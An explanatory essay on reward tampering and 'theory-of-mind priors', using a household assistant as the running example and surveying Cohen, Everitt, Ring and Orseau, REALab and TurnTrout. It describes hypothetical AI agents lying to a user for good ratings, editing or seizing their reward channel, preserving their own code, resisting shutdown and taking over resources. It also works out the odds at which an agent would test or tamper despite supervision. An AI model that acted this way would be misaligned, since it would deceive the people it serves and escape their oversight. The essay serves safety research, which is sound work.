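# Theory-of-mind priors for explaining rewards through other people's experiences

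## Background: what a reward signal is and what could explain it

Engineers train many AI systems with rewards. The system acts and receives a number, and training makes the behaviour that preceded high numbers more likely. The engineers intend the number to represent something they care about, often a person's satisfaction. But the number reaches the system through equipment, so a system able to model its surroundings could explain the number by the person or by the equipment. A theory-of-mind prior is a built-in preference for explaining rewards by what somebody else feels or thinks.

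### Ana's ratings

Take a household assistant that works for Ana, who has a dust allergy. After each task Ana rates the work from 0 to 10. Her rating appears on a screen in the hall, a program copies it from the screen into a file, and the training algorithm reads the file. One morning the assistant vacuums the bedroom, and the file then holds a 9. At least four hypotheses would account for that 9:

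- Ana feels better. She breathes easily in the clean room, and the reward tracks how things are for her (the experience explanation).
- Ana judges the work good. The reward tracks what she believes or says about the room, whether or not she is right (the judgement explanation).
- The screen shows a high number, and the reward tracks the screen (an artifact explanation).
- The file holds a high number, and the reward tracks the file (also an artifact explanation, one step further down the line).

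As long as the assistant does its chores and leaves the equipment alone, all four predict the same rewards. They part company once it can deceive Ana or interfere with the screen or the file:

| What happens | Reward expected if it tracks Ana's feelings | Ana's judgement | the screen | the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant vacuums, and Ana rates the work 9 | high | high | high | high |
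| It skips the room, and Ana notices and gives a 2 | low | low | low | low |
| It skips the room but says it vacuumed, and Ana gives a 9 and goes on sneezing | low | high | high | high |
| It skips the room, Ana gives a 2, and it makes the screen show 9 | low | low | high | high |
| It skips the room, Ana gives a 2, and it writes 9 into the file | low | low | low | high |

Only the top two rows occur in ordinary use. In the other three, the training algorithm reads a 9 every time, so the file hypothesis always correctly predicts the number that arrives. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a similar argument that no observation can refute an agent's conclusion that the goal was to have the reward sent.

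An assistant would also act differently under each hypothesis. Under the experience explanation, it would vacuum under the bed, where Ana never looks, because the dust there makes her sneeze. Under the judgement explanation, it would do whatever leaves Ana believing that the room is clean, and a confident lie takes less effort than vacuuming. Under the screen and file hypotheses, it would have no reason to care about the room, and would have reason to care about Ana only because she might correct the number.

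Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward "reward tampering". They distinguish it from gaming, where the agent leaves that process alone and exploits a badly designed rule. Writing a 9 into the file is tampering, whereas leaving the vacuum running in the hallway would be gaming if Ana's rule had been "a point for every minute the vacuum runs". Engineers often train the reward function from human feedback, and Everitt and colleagues mention the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's influence on that training or on later updates, as when an agent designs its own update. The term can be stretched to cover lying to Ana for a good rating. Her rating is itself the reward, so no reward function is being trained, but the lie still corrupts the feedback through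 the person who gives it.

### The number and the channel that carries it

Ana's assistant uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that Michael Cohen, the first author of the 2022 paper, describes in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A program called an agent produces actions and receives observations and rewards. It learns how its actions lead to later rewards and picks actions to make those rewards large. Ana's assistant tries vacuuming, dusting and doing nothing, finds that 9s tend to follow vacuuming, and vacuums more. Her household is a small version of Cohen's "ultimate example" of the method, in which a person at a computer reports how happy they are with the world and an AI tries to improve the world as that person judges it.

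Reinforcement learning specifies very little about what a reward means. Its guiding assumption, the reward hypothesis, is that any goal or purpose can be recast as maximising the expected total of a single received number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the field's dogmas and argues that researchers should stay open to other ways of describing goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points to an ambiguity in the word "received". The agent may be able to compute the number from its own observations, or an outside observer may supply it, as with Ana's rating. The mathematics doesn't need to include what the observer felt or believed in either case. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) makes the related criticism that traditional reinforcement learning optimises externally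 defined rewards and lacks the representational depth to reason about mental states.

Between the observer and the learner lies the reward channel, the physical chain that carries the reward from its source. In Ana's house it runs from her rating through the screen and the copying program to the file. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the channel a place in the mathematics. A principal (the person the agent works for) looks at the state of the world *s* and issues an inner reward *u\**(*s*), where *u\** is the principal's true utility function, a rule that says how good each state is. The agent never sees the inner reward. It sees an observed reward

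*r* = *d*ₛ(*u\**(*s*)),

where *d*ₛ describes what the channel does to the number in state *s*. In a healthy channel *d*ₛ changes nothing. If Ana's assistant fixes the file at 10, *d*ₛ returns 10 whatever Ana thinks. The model captures the gap between a person and a file very well. It does not capture the gap between Ana's feelings and Ana's judgement, because its principal always evaluates the true state and nobody can fool it. A lie about vacuuming has no natural place in the equation.

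The chain matters because an AI could learn to want any link in it. In *Reward Button Alignment*, Byrnes (2025) imagines wiring a future AI's reward to a physical button on a wall. He predicts that the AI would come to want the button pressed, much as an animal comes to want an addictive drug, because the press is a conspicuous event that comes reliably and immediately before the reward. Such an AI would do useful work in exchange for presses until it had a better way of getting them. With more power, it might seize the button or drug the person into pressing it. Byrnes calls the scheme "a terrible plan" and analyses it mainly to find out how it would fail. The same reasoning suggests that the assistant in Ana's house is more likely to come to want the screen to light up than to want Ana to breathe more easily. The screen lights up just before the reward arrives, whereas her breathing may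 ease earlier or later, and the assistant can't see it directly.

All of this assumes that the learner has some hypothesis about its reward, and it is disputed whether trained systems do. Cohen argues that capable systems must form such hypotheses to do well on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose an agent gets fifty tries at each of a long series of new video games. To do well, it has to guess early what earns reward in each game, test the guess, and use the remaining tries to exploit what it found. He allows that a narrow task may not need such reasoning.

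The opposing argument comes from the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, which a commenter quotes beneath *Reward Button Alignment*. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot bins some trash, training strengthens the computations that were active at the time, and those were about trash. The robot may end up valuing tidy floors and not caring about the button. Byrnes replies that the essay's author probably had in mind algorithms that adjust behaviour directly, while he is thinking of agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Both could be right about the systems they have in mind. A bias toward some explanations of reward over others can affect a learner only if the learner represents the causes of its reward, or at least behaves as if it did.

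### Priors, biases and other minds

Bayesian statistics supplies the terms for choosing among hypotheses. A prior is the probability a learner gives a hypothesis before it sees the data at hand. Ana's assistant might start with 0.4 on her feelings, 0.3 on her judgement, 0.2 on the screen and 0.1 on the file. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the data, and each of the four might assign 0.9 to a high reward after vacuuming. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the data have come in. Bayes' rule computes it for a hypothesis *h* and a reward *r*:

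*P*(*h* | *r*) = *P*(*h*) × *P*(*r* | *h*) / *P*(*r*).

*P*(*r*) is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors, which here is 0.9. The posterior for Ana's feelings is then 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 0.4, the same as the prior, and more mornings of honest vacuuming wouldn't change it.

Everitt and Hutter use the same rule to let an agent learn what its principal values. The agent's hypotheses are utility functions. In their example, a chess program doesn't know at first which positions count as wins and works this out from its rewards. The designer has to supply the prior over utility functions, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify one robustly. They also give "make humans happy" as an example of a vague, high-level goal that is hard to write down by hand. A theory-of-mind prior could be read as a partial answer to their open question, since it would favour utility functions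 that depend on how people are doing. This is an inference from their framework that the paper does not make.

Few modern systems contain an explicit table of probabilities, so a broader term is also useful. An inductive bias is anything in a learner's design or earlier training that makes it prefer one explanation among those that fit the data equally well. A prior is an inductive bias written as a probability. If Ana's assistant had been trained on many novels before it entered her house, it might favour her feelings as the explanation even if nobody had assigned that explanation a probability of 0.4.

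Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and feelings to them. *MindPower* (2025), which presents a test of this ability for AI agents with bodies, adds that the agent uses these inferences to guide its own actions. Suppose the assistant moves Ana's glasses from the drawer to the shelf while she is out. If it has a working theory of mind, it will expect her to look in the drawer, because she believes they are still there.

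### The proposal

The proposal is to build a learner that favours some explanations of its past rewards over others that fit equally well. It gives more weight to explanations in which the reward tracks another agent's mental states, such as feelings or judgements, and less to those in which the reward tracks an object in the reward channel, such as a screen or a file.

The theory-of-mind prior is not an established method and has no founding paper. It combines ideas from AI safety theory, cognitive science and developmental psychology, most of which were developed to answer other questions. Cohen comes nearest to stating it, in the Hear This Idea interview. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between zero and one. A camera films the box, and software turns the image into a reward that travels down a wire. The agent could model its reward as the number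 on the box, the number the camera sees, or the number on the wire, and all three models fit the past equally well. One of the hosts suggests covering the camera with a sheet of paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that moves like this might make the camera model more and more complicated to represent, until the agent ignored it "by having some huge inductive bias against it". He doesn't claim that this would work, but he would like people to find out whether it is reasonable.

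Cohen's bias counts against explaining reward by the camera or the wire. It protects the explanation that reward depends on the number on a box, and it doesn't favour explanations involving minds. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), a cognitive science paper, comes closer to the claim that a learner should lean towards people. It argues that praise and punishment from a person work best when the learner treats them as information about the value of an action, which requires inferring the teacher's goals and intentions. The paper contrasts this with ordinary reward-maximising and doesn't discuss screens or files. Neither source connects this account to Cohen's worry.

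The proposal as stated also favours two explanations, experience and judgement, without specifying which to prefer, though they have different implications for whether to lie to Ana. A bias towards mental states in general could produce an assistant that never touches the file but deceives her every week.

### Two ideas it resembles

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn from grounded rewards, signals that arise from the environment, so that they aren't limited to strategies humans already appreciate. Some of these signals would come from people. For example, a user could report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they felt after exercise, or how badly their head hurt. Silver and Sutton also suggest using users' reported satisfaction to adjust the reward function over time. Byrnes quotes this passage in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved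 Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), then argues that the plan won't work.

Such schemes change what the number measures, while the theory-of-mind prior concerns what the learner takes the number to be about. Either can change without the other. If Ana reported her sneezing instead of rating the vacuuming, her report would still pass through a screen and a file, and the learner could still explain the number in any of the four ways.

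Human sympathy looks like a counterexample, since people seem to respond to a friend's suffering without any rating in between. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) places this response inside the reward function itself. Sympathy Reward occurs when someone sees or believes that a friend is happy or suffering, even if the friend is far away. Approval Reward occurs when someone thinks well of us, or when we imagine that they do. Building either into a machine would add a new source of reward, whereas the theory-of-mind proposal keeps Ana's ratings as the source and concerns how to interpret them.

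Skill at inferring what others think is also distinct from a bias toward explaining reward through their experiences. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to infer what another player intends in settings such as Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. From each observation, the network estimates the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as fetching an onion from the pile, and training corrects these estimates against the true labels. This helps the system work with a stranger, but it doesn't lead the system to assume anything about where its own reward comes from. The skill also doesn't make a system kind. *MindPower* lists conflict and deception alongside cooperation as settings where such reasoning matters. An assistant could have an excellent theory of mind, knowing precisely which lies Ana would believe, and still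 treat the file as the thing that counts. Another assistant might have the bias but lack the skill, and vacuum at six in the morning because it wrongly believes Ana enjoys that.

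## Why reward data alone cannot tell people from screens and files

Ana's assistant would need no built-in preference for people if it could eventually learn from its rewards that they came from her. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent can't learn this from rewards alone. Experimenting would make things worse, because the obvious test favours the equipment over the person as the source of the rewards. Cohen sets out the argument's six assumptions one at a time in the Hear This Idea interview. A theory-of-mind prior would be a way of making one of them false.

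### The box and the camera

People make mistakes when they report on the state of the world, so the thought experiment starts from the magic box described earlier, whose reports are always right. Cohen asks whether an agent that learned from these reports would improve the world.

The number still has to reach the agent through the camera and a program that reads the digits. One of the hosts asks why the engineers couldn't tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answers that he has seen no convincing proposal for turning such a sentence into a program that picks actions as the sentence's author intended, though he doesn't call it impossible. Language models now follow such sentences fairly well, but engineers use rewards to train them to do so, which raises the same question about those rewards.

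The agent builds up a long record of actions and rewards. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera captures. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so both models fit the record, however long it grows. "Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it. Cohen takes the terms from the philosophical problem of distal content, which asks why a thought is about a tree and not about the light travelling from it to the eye.

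In Ana's house, the explanations that mention Ana are distal and the ones that mention the screen or the file are proximal. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the 2022 paper, describes an agent that gets a reward when its camera detects a human smile. The agent could conclude that the reward depends on the state of the camera's sensor, in which case a printed photograph of a smiling person, glued over the lens, would earn the same reward as a happy person.

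### Six assumptions

Having two models in mind does no harm by itself. Cohen needs these assumptions to get from there to an agent that seizes control of its reward:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it knows when information is worth its price.
3. It doesn't start out finding the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
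4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over the reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The assumption about rational planning requires only that an agent test its models when the test is worthwhile. If an agent thinks one model is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards, it is rational not to test. If it thinks the models are about equally likely and it will be acting for years, an easy test is worthwhile. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that reason this way, but he has designed one that doesn't, and he considers that a reason to think his design could be safe.

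The assumption that tests require little sacrifice depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Brilliant agents can usually think of such tests. But for an agent that cares only about the next few rewards, even a quick experiment uses up much of the time it cares about, and Cohen says the assumption could then fail.

### A sheet of paper in front of the lens

Suppose the box shows 0.3, and the agent slides a sheet of paper marked 0.9 between the box and the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.3 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The camera films the paper, the program reads the digits, and the agent receives a reward of 0.9. It now remembers a reward that matched the number on camera but not the number on the box. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short version of the argument, the agent then maximises the number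 its camera records.

The test could not have favoured the explanation that reward depends on the box. The learning algorithm uses the signal that arrives through the wire, so a change to the box alters the reward only if it gets through the camera, while a change nearer the agent's end of the chain alters the reward even when the box stays the same. Likewise, an agent that then tampered with the wire would find that the camera model fails too, so each experiment moves the agent further from what the engineers cared about.

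The sheet of paper refutes only a strict version of the distal model, on which every reward equals the number on the box. An agent could hold a looser version, on which the reward reports the number on the box unless something blocks the camera's view, in which case the reward is wrong. This version also predicts 0.9 when the sheet is there, so the test doesn't rule it out. Everitt and Hutter's equation allows for this version because it has a separate term for what the channel does to the number. No further experiment would settle whether the 0.9 was an error or the real goal. The 2022 paper's summary is that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

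Cohen doesn't discuss the looser model in the interview, so what follows is an inference. A useful theory-of-mind prior would have to favour something like "my reward is Ana's rating, except when something has interfered with the screen or the file", because the first accident with the screen would refute the simpler "my reward is Ana's rating". The learner would also need some idea of what counts as interference.

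### Keeping the reward safe

An agent that has settled on the proximal model wants the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible. One of the hosts suggests that it might hack its own memory to keep the stored reward at its maximum. Cohen replies that this would work only until somebody noticed and shut it down, perhaps the next day. To keep its reward high for a million years, the agent has to deal with people who might interfere, and even with comets, because it prefers a one in ten million chance of losing its reward to a one in a million chance. More energy always makes the reward a little safer, but people need some of that energy to grow food.

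This is why Cohen needs the last two assumptions, and it also limits what he predicts. He doubts that a moderately capable agent would tamper in any way that looked bad, because people would turn it off and it would lose future rewards. That reasoning applies only to agents that foresee being turned off.

In Cohen's example, the reward comes from someone at a computer entering a number for how satisfied they are. An agent convinced of the distal model thinks its reward depends on the person's satisfaction, so it has a reason not to take over the world, because the person might not be satisfied with that. An agent that thinks its reward depends on the number has no such reason. It therefore matters which explanation the agent starts with, although an agent that cared about satisfaction might still look for easier ways to produce it.

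### The assumption that a bias would break

The Conversation piece states the assumption of comparable plausibility as a requirement that the agent not have "strong innate convictions" about seemingly minor details of the world. A theory-of-mind prior would be such a conviction.

Cohen thinks that some existing systems already have one. Suppose a program that learns to play chess has two possible models of its reward. In the first, it gets a reward for winning. In the second, a computer on a planet called Earth simulates a chess game, and the program gets a reward when that computer registers a win. The second model is closer to the physical truth, and it would turn out to be right if the program could ever create a situation where the two models predicted different rewards. But the second model is so much more complicated that a rational agent would give it too little weight to use even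 one move testing it, so the program keeps trying to win at chess. It's also hard to see what the test would be, since the program can act only by moving pieces.

The protection comes from the task being narrow. A chess program has no other use for ideas like "computer" and "planet", so a hypothesis that involves them is complex to represent. An agent that works in the world has to model cameras and computers anyway, and Cohen points out that the hypothesis that reward depends on what the camera sees then adds very little complexity. His assumption is therefore more likely to hold for the agents that could act on that hypothesis.

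The same reasoning makes explanations that involve people somewhat more plausible, though Cohen doesn't draw this conclusion himself. An assistant that lives with Ana has to model what she knows, wants and dislikes to do its job. Once it has that model, "the reward depends on whether Ana feels better" is simple to represent too. But this makes the explanation about Ana only about as plausible as the one about the screen. For the chess result to apply here, the screen explanation would have to be far less plausible than the one about Ana, and familiarity with people doesn't make it so.

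Engineers could try to create the gap during training by covering the camera. Cohen works through this idea, which came from the hosts, and supposes that the engineers press a button whenever a reward doesn't count. The distal model stays the same. The proximal model becomes "the reward equals what the camera sees, as long as nobody is pressing the button". While somebody is pressing it, the model can predict anything, because no reward arrives to contradict it. So the proximal model still fits the data with this one extra condition.

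One extra condition is a small handicap, and the "huge inductive bias" that Cohen wants people to investigate would require a great many of them. The button is meant to make the agent less likely to form the idea in the first place. It isn't meant to stop the agent after that, since an agent able to take over the world could also deal with a button.

A bias of this kind also has to favor the right explanation of reward. Cohen imagines a chatbot that has become convinced that reward consists in hearing a user say words like "perfect, that's great". That is a huge inductive bias about a person, but because words pass through equipment just as ratings do, it still leaves open a model on which the agent need only interfere with what the microphone picks up. A bias toward what people say would protect Ana less well than a bias toward how she feels, because the learner can produce the words without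 her.

Strong biases also have drawbacks. In goal misgeneralisation, a well-known failure, an agent learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong. If a video game always puts the star at the right-hand edge of the screen during training, an agent may learn to run right and later ignore a star on the left. Cohen describes this as a lack of open-mindedness. An advanced agent should try one goal, see whether reward follows, and switch if it doesn't. He expects agents to be less capable if they become convinced too early of one of several indistinguishable hypotheses. The theory-of-mind prior requires this sort of conviction on one question, whether the reward is about a person or about the equipment. If that conviction spread to other questions, the assistant might be sure from the first day that Ana likes the windows open, and keep opening them while her ratings fell.

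### Agents that could corrupt their own reward

Ring and Orseau (2011) raised this worry before the magic box was proposed. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they gave agents a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and that no real computer could run. The box at first passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at any step.

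Ring and Orseau compared four agents with different objectives. The reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to output a reward of 1 forever. The goal-seeking agent, which aims for a certain pattern of observations, sets the box to produce that pattern. The prediction-seeking agent, which is scored on how well it predicts its next observation, makes the box output something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it seeks observations it can't predict and can learn nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

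For the reinforcement-learning agent they also work out how sure it must be that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box and *r* the average reward it expects to earn honestly if there is one. Using the box brings in at least *p*. Leaving it alone brings in at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The first amount exceeds the second when

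*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

Success at the real task therefore delays the switch to the box but doesn't prevent it. An agent that earns 0.5 on average will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, and one that earns 0.9 will switch by the time it is about 91 per cent sure.

They then let the environment read and change the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because the box already supplies the maximum reward and the agent only has to survive to collect it. Cohen's agent, which guards its camera against comets, is in much the same position.

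These results are arguments about ideal agents. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to watch real learning algorithms in a similar situation. In most simulated worlds, the simulator sends the reward directly to the agent, and the agent cannot interfere with it. REALab, a platform built at DeepMind, instead stores the reward in physical objects inside the simulated world.

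The reward is usually stored in a pair of blocks called a register, as the distance between them along one axis. To record a new reward, the program that gives feedback moves one block, the offset block, to the correct distance from the original position of the other, the base block. The agent's learning algorithm reads the reward by measuring the current distance between the blocks. If the agent knocks the offset block, the reading is wrong until the next reward is written, but if it moves the base block, every later reading is wrong too.

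In the test task, the agent walked around a large room where small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple, worth 10, lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor, and collecting it ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues ran three kinds of agent on this task, and Kumar and colleagues describe what the agents did without giving scores:

| Agent | What the register held | What the agent did |
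|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | the change in its score | went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples |
| Imitation learning | the action a skilled demonstrator would take | gathered apples and ignored the blocks, doing somewhat worse than the demonstrator |
| Learning from advice | a rating of the action it was considering | gathered apples, but picked up a block whenever it came close to one |

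The first agent tampered because moving the blocks changed the reading far more than any apple could. It needed no theory about where its reward came from, because training strengthened whatever behavior produced high readings. REALab therefore shows that a learner can end up tampering in a simpler way, at least where the equipment is within easy reach and nobody is there to switch the agent off, but it doesn't test Cohen's assumptions. Relying on short-sightedness is also risky. The agent that learned from advice looked only one step ahead, which stopped it from tampering only until an apple happened to lie next to a block.

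There was no person in the room, so none of the agents could have explained its reward by somebody's feelings. Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks to represent people as well as machines, and a displaced block can represent a user whose preferences the system has changed. They add that accidental tampering is harder to avoid when an agent's task involves talking to its supervisor than when it involves moving objects. They can measure the gap between the value written to a register and the value read from it, but have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from a failure to keep the equipment working.

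### Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

The main objection to Cohen's argument concerns its starting assumption, an agent that tries to work out where its reward comes from and get more of it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, rejects this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that training will not in general produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward.

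Its reason is that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, as in the earlier example of the robot and the trash. Someone who enjoys eating pizza with friends becomes more likely to have the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Thoughts about reward become stronger only if the person was already having them. If the robot later learns that a button causes its rewards, it can also work out that pressing the button would make it care about buttons and the trash would then stay on the floor, so it doesn't press the button.

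TurnTrout starts from the same ambiguity as Cohen. If the goal in a training task is always the only red object, then selecting agents for high reward also selects them, just as strongly, for reaching red things. The data don't separate the reward from whatever reliably comes with it. Cohen concludes that a capable agent will notice the ambiguity and run a test to resolve it, while TurnTrout concludes that the agent will by then be pursuing one of the things that came with the reward and will have no motive to run the test.

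In the interview, Cohen replies by dropping the word "reward". The agent in his series of video games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation whatever it is called. He also finds it hard to believe that a system could collect reward far better than any person without trying to. For narrow systems, he thinks the two sides are describing the same fact in different words. Others say that a chess program just wants to win, while he says that it believes reward comes from winning. He prefers his wording because it makes clear that this outcome requires an enormous inductive bias, which lets us ask where the bias came from.

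In those terms, TurnTrout's robot has a strong bias toward trash, and the disagreement is over whether ordinary training produces such biases without anyone designing them in. TurnTrout observes that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. He argues that a learning algorithm with a good model of the world can train on imagined cases, including cases where a goal that used to go along with reward no longer does, and can correct the agent before any such case occurs. His answer is persuasive for algorithms that train on imagined cases. It is weaker against methods that don't use such a model, and a later note limits TurnTrout's essay to those methods.

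Byrnes's earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, covers agents that do plan with a learned model. Byrnes pictures such a system as an agent with desires plus a simple process that edits them. When a reward comes as a surprise, the process makes whatever the agent was thinking about more desirable. The agent plans to get what it desires, which may or may not include the reward signal itself. Byrnes expects something like the human case, where most people want to feel good but also care about other things.

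Timing affects whether a learner would settle on a person or a screen as the explanation for its reward. According to Byrnes, credit goes mainly to what comes just before the surprise. This makes the reward signal itself a poor candidate but favours a button or a lit screen, as in *Reward Button Alignment*. The learner may also be biased toward simple features of what it senses over abstract ideas. That would favour the screen too, since a bright number is easier to pick out than somebody's relief, though Byrnes says he is still confused about how this bias works.

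The remaining consideration, which he calls "finders keepers", could favour people. Once an agent can predict its rewards from one idea, the rewards stop being surprising and the editing process makes no further changes. A child who learns that candy is good, and later that certain brain signals go along with it, doesn't start wanting the brain signals. Likewise, if Ana's assistant learned to predict its rewards from her comfort before it knew about the file, finding out about the file might change nothing.

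Language models complicate this, because they learn about rewards from text before they receive any. In a December 2025 follow-up, TurnTrout therefore withdraws the original essay's argument that thoughts about reward would come too late in training to become an agent's main motive. A language model can have such thoughts from the start, and it may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward. TurnTrout now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than in 2022, while still predicting that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. The same change weakens "finders keepers" as a protection for Ana. A language model already has concepts of both people's comfort and files with numbers in them before its first reward, so her comfort no longer has the advantage of being learned first.

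## The bias written as a prior, and what it can and cannot do

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong a bias toward Ana must be to survive an experiment like putting the sheet of paper in front of the lens. The answer depends on what the bias is about. A bias about what predicts the reward weakens each time the assistant edits the file and receives the edited number as its reward. A bias about what Ana values can last much longer, provided the assistant knows enough about how the number got into the file.

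### Odds before and after an edit

Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another. Suppose the designers make the experience explanation 1000 times as probable as the file explanation, and leave the judgement and screen explanations aside for now. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

odds after = odds before × *P*(reward | experience) / *P*(reward | file).

On ordinary mornings, a high reward after vacuuming has probability 0.9 under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is still 1 and the odds stay at 1000 to 1.

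One day the assistant skips the bedroom. Ana sneezes all evening and gives a 2, and the assistant writes a 9 into the file. That 9 had a probability of 0.99 under the file explanation but only 0.01 under the experience explanation, which allows for an occasional glitch. The odds in favor of the experience explanation are now 1000 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 10 to 1. If the assistant does the same thing again, they fall to about 1 to 10, which makes the file explanation more probable.

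Stronger priors last longer, but not by much:

| Starting odds for experience over file | After one edit | After two | After three | Edits needed to reverse the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 970 | 2 |
| 1 million to 1 | 10,101 to 1 | 102 to 1 | about even | 4 |
| 1 billion to 1 | 10 million to 1 | 102,030 to 1 | 1031 to 1 | 5 |

Making the bias a million times stronger lets it withstand three more edits, because each edit divides the odds by 99. This assumes that glitches are independent of one another. If the file might have jammed at 9, a second 9 would be less surprising and the odds would fall more slowly. The assistant needn't do anything wrong for the odds to move, since a bug that wrote 9s on Ana's bad days would have the same effect.

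Real systems don't compute this sum. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, note that a neural network favours some parameter settings over others, which loosely resembles a prior, but it updates imperfectly. They warn against reading too much into Bayesian results for practical agents. They also expect agents to get closer to the Bayesian ideal as they become more intelligent, and the more intelligent agents are the ones that could edit a file without anybody noticing.

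### When a learner would skip the test

An assistant that never edits the file never sees the evidence, so the prior might do its work by making the experiment look like a waste of effort. Let *q* be the probability that the assistant gives to the file explanation, *c* the reward it gives up by testing, and *G* the extra reward it could collect if it learned that the file explanation was true. If one test settles the matter, the expected gain is *q* × *G*, and a rational learner skips the test when

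*q* < *c* / *G*.

If testing loses the assistant 1 and could gain it 10,000, it skips the test only if *q* is below 1 in 10,000. Odds of 1000 to 1 aren't enough. They put *q* at 1 in 1001, so the assistant expects to gain almost 10 for a loss of 1. If the first edit leaves it unsure, the second looks far more attractive, because *q* has risen to about 1 in 11.

Doctors face a similar choice when a disease is unlikely and a test has risks. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-off probabilities of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats without testing. Similarly, an assistant in Ana's house that was nearly sure about the file would be above the second threshold, so it would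 stop experimenting and write in a 10 every evening.

The gain depends on how long the assistant expects to be running. One extra point a day adds up to 10,000 in about 27 years, and an agent that planned over a million days would need a prior below one in a million to skip the test. Supervision makes the test less attractive. If there is a 5 per cent chance that Ana finds out and switches the assistant off, and it would lose 10,000 points of future ratings as a result, the expected loss from the test rises by about 500 points. The assistant then skips the test whenever *q* is below roughly 1 in 20, so even a weak bias is enough, but only while Ana is able to find out.

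### A prior that never wears away

A prior can be made permanent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a prior they call dogmatic for AIXI, the ideal agent that Ring and Orseau also used. They take any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a computer could follow. They then assign most of the prior to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from it.

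An obedient agent sees the same things in the punishing world as in a normal one, so the probability it gives the punishing world never changes. Leike and Hutter set that probability at 1/(1 + *ε*), where *ε* is a small number and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Disobedience can then be worth at most *ε*/(1 + *ε*). If *ε* is 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure of punishment, and it obeys as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01.

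An assistant with a prior like this about editing files would never edit one. The same construction works just as well for any other policy that earns some reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a dogmatic prior can trap AIXI in any loop with nonzero expected rewards and stop it from taking "a single exploratory action". Ana's assistant might vacuum the hallway every day for years because it was certain that entering the bedroom would lead to ruin. The prior also has nothing to do with Ana, since the assistant could believe that only the file mattered and still avoid editing it.

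AIXI researchers regard this as a defect and know how to repair it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. This repair would make Ana's assistant dangerous again, because the assistant would eventually draw the file explanation and act on it.

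So a prior over what predicts the reward delays the problem without removing it. The delay could be useful in a system that runs briefly under close supervision. But the file explanation predicts the reward better whenever the two explanations disagree, and a learner that keeps observing the reward will learn this unless something prevents them from ever disagreeing.

### The reward as evidence about Ana

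We don't need to keep the assistant from discovering that the file determines the number. If its goal were Ana's comfort, and it used the number only to find out how she was, it could know this and not care. A nurse likewise reads a thermometer to find out how a patient is, and holding it under the hot tap would not help with that.

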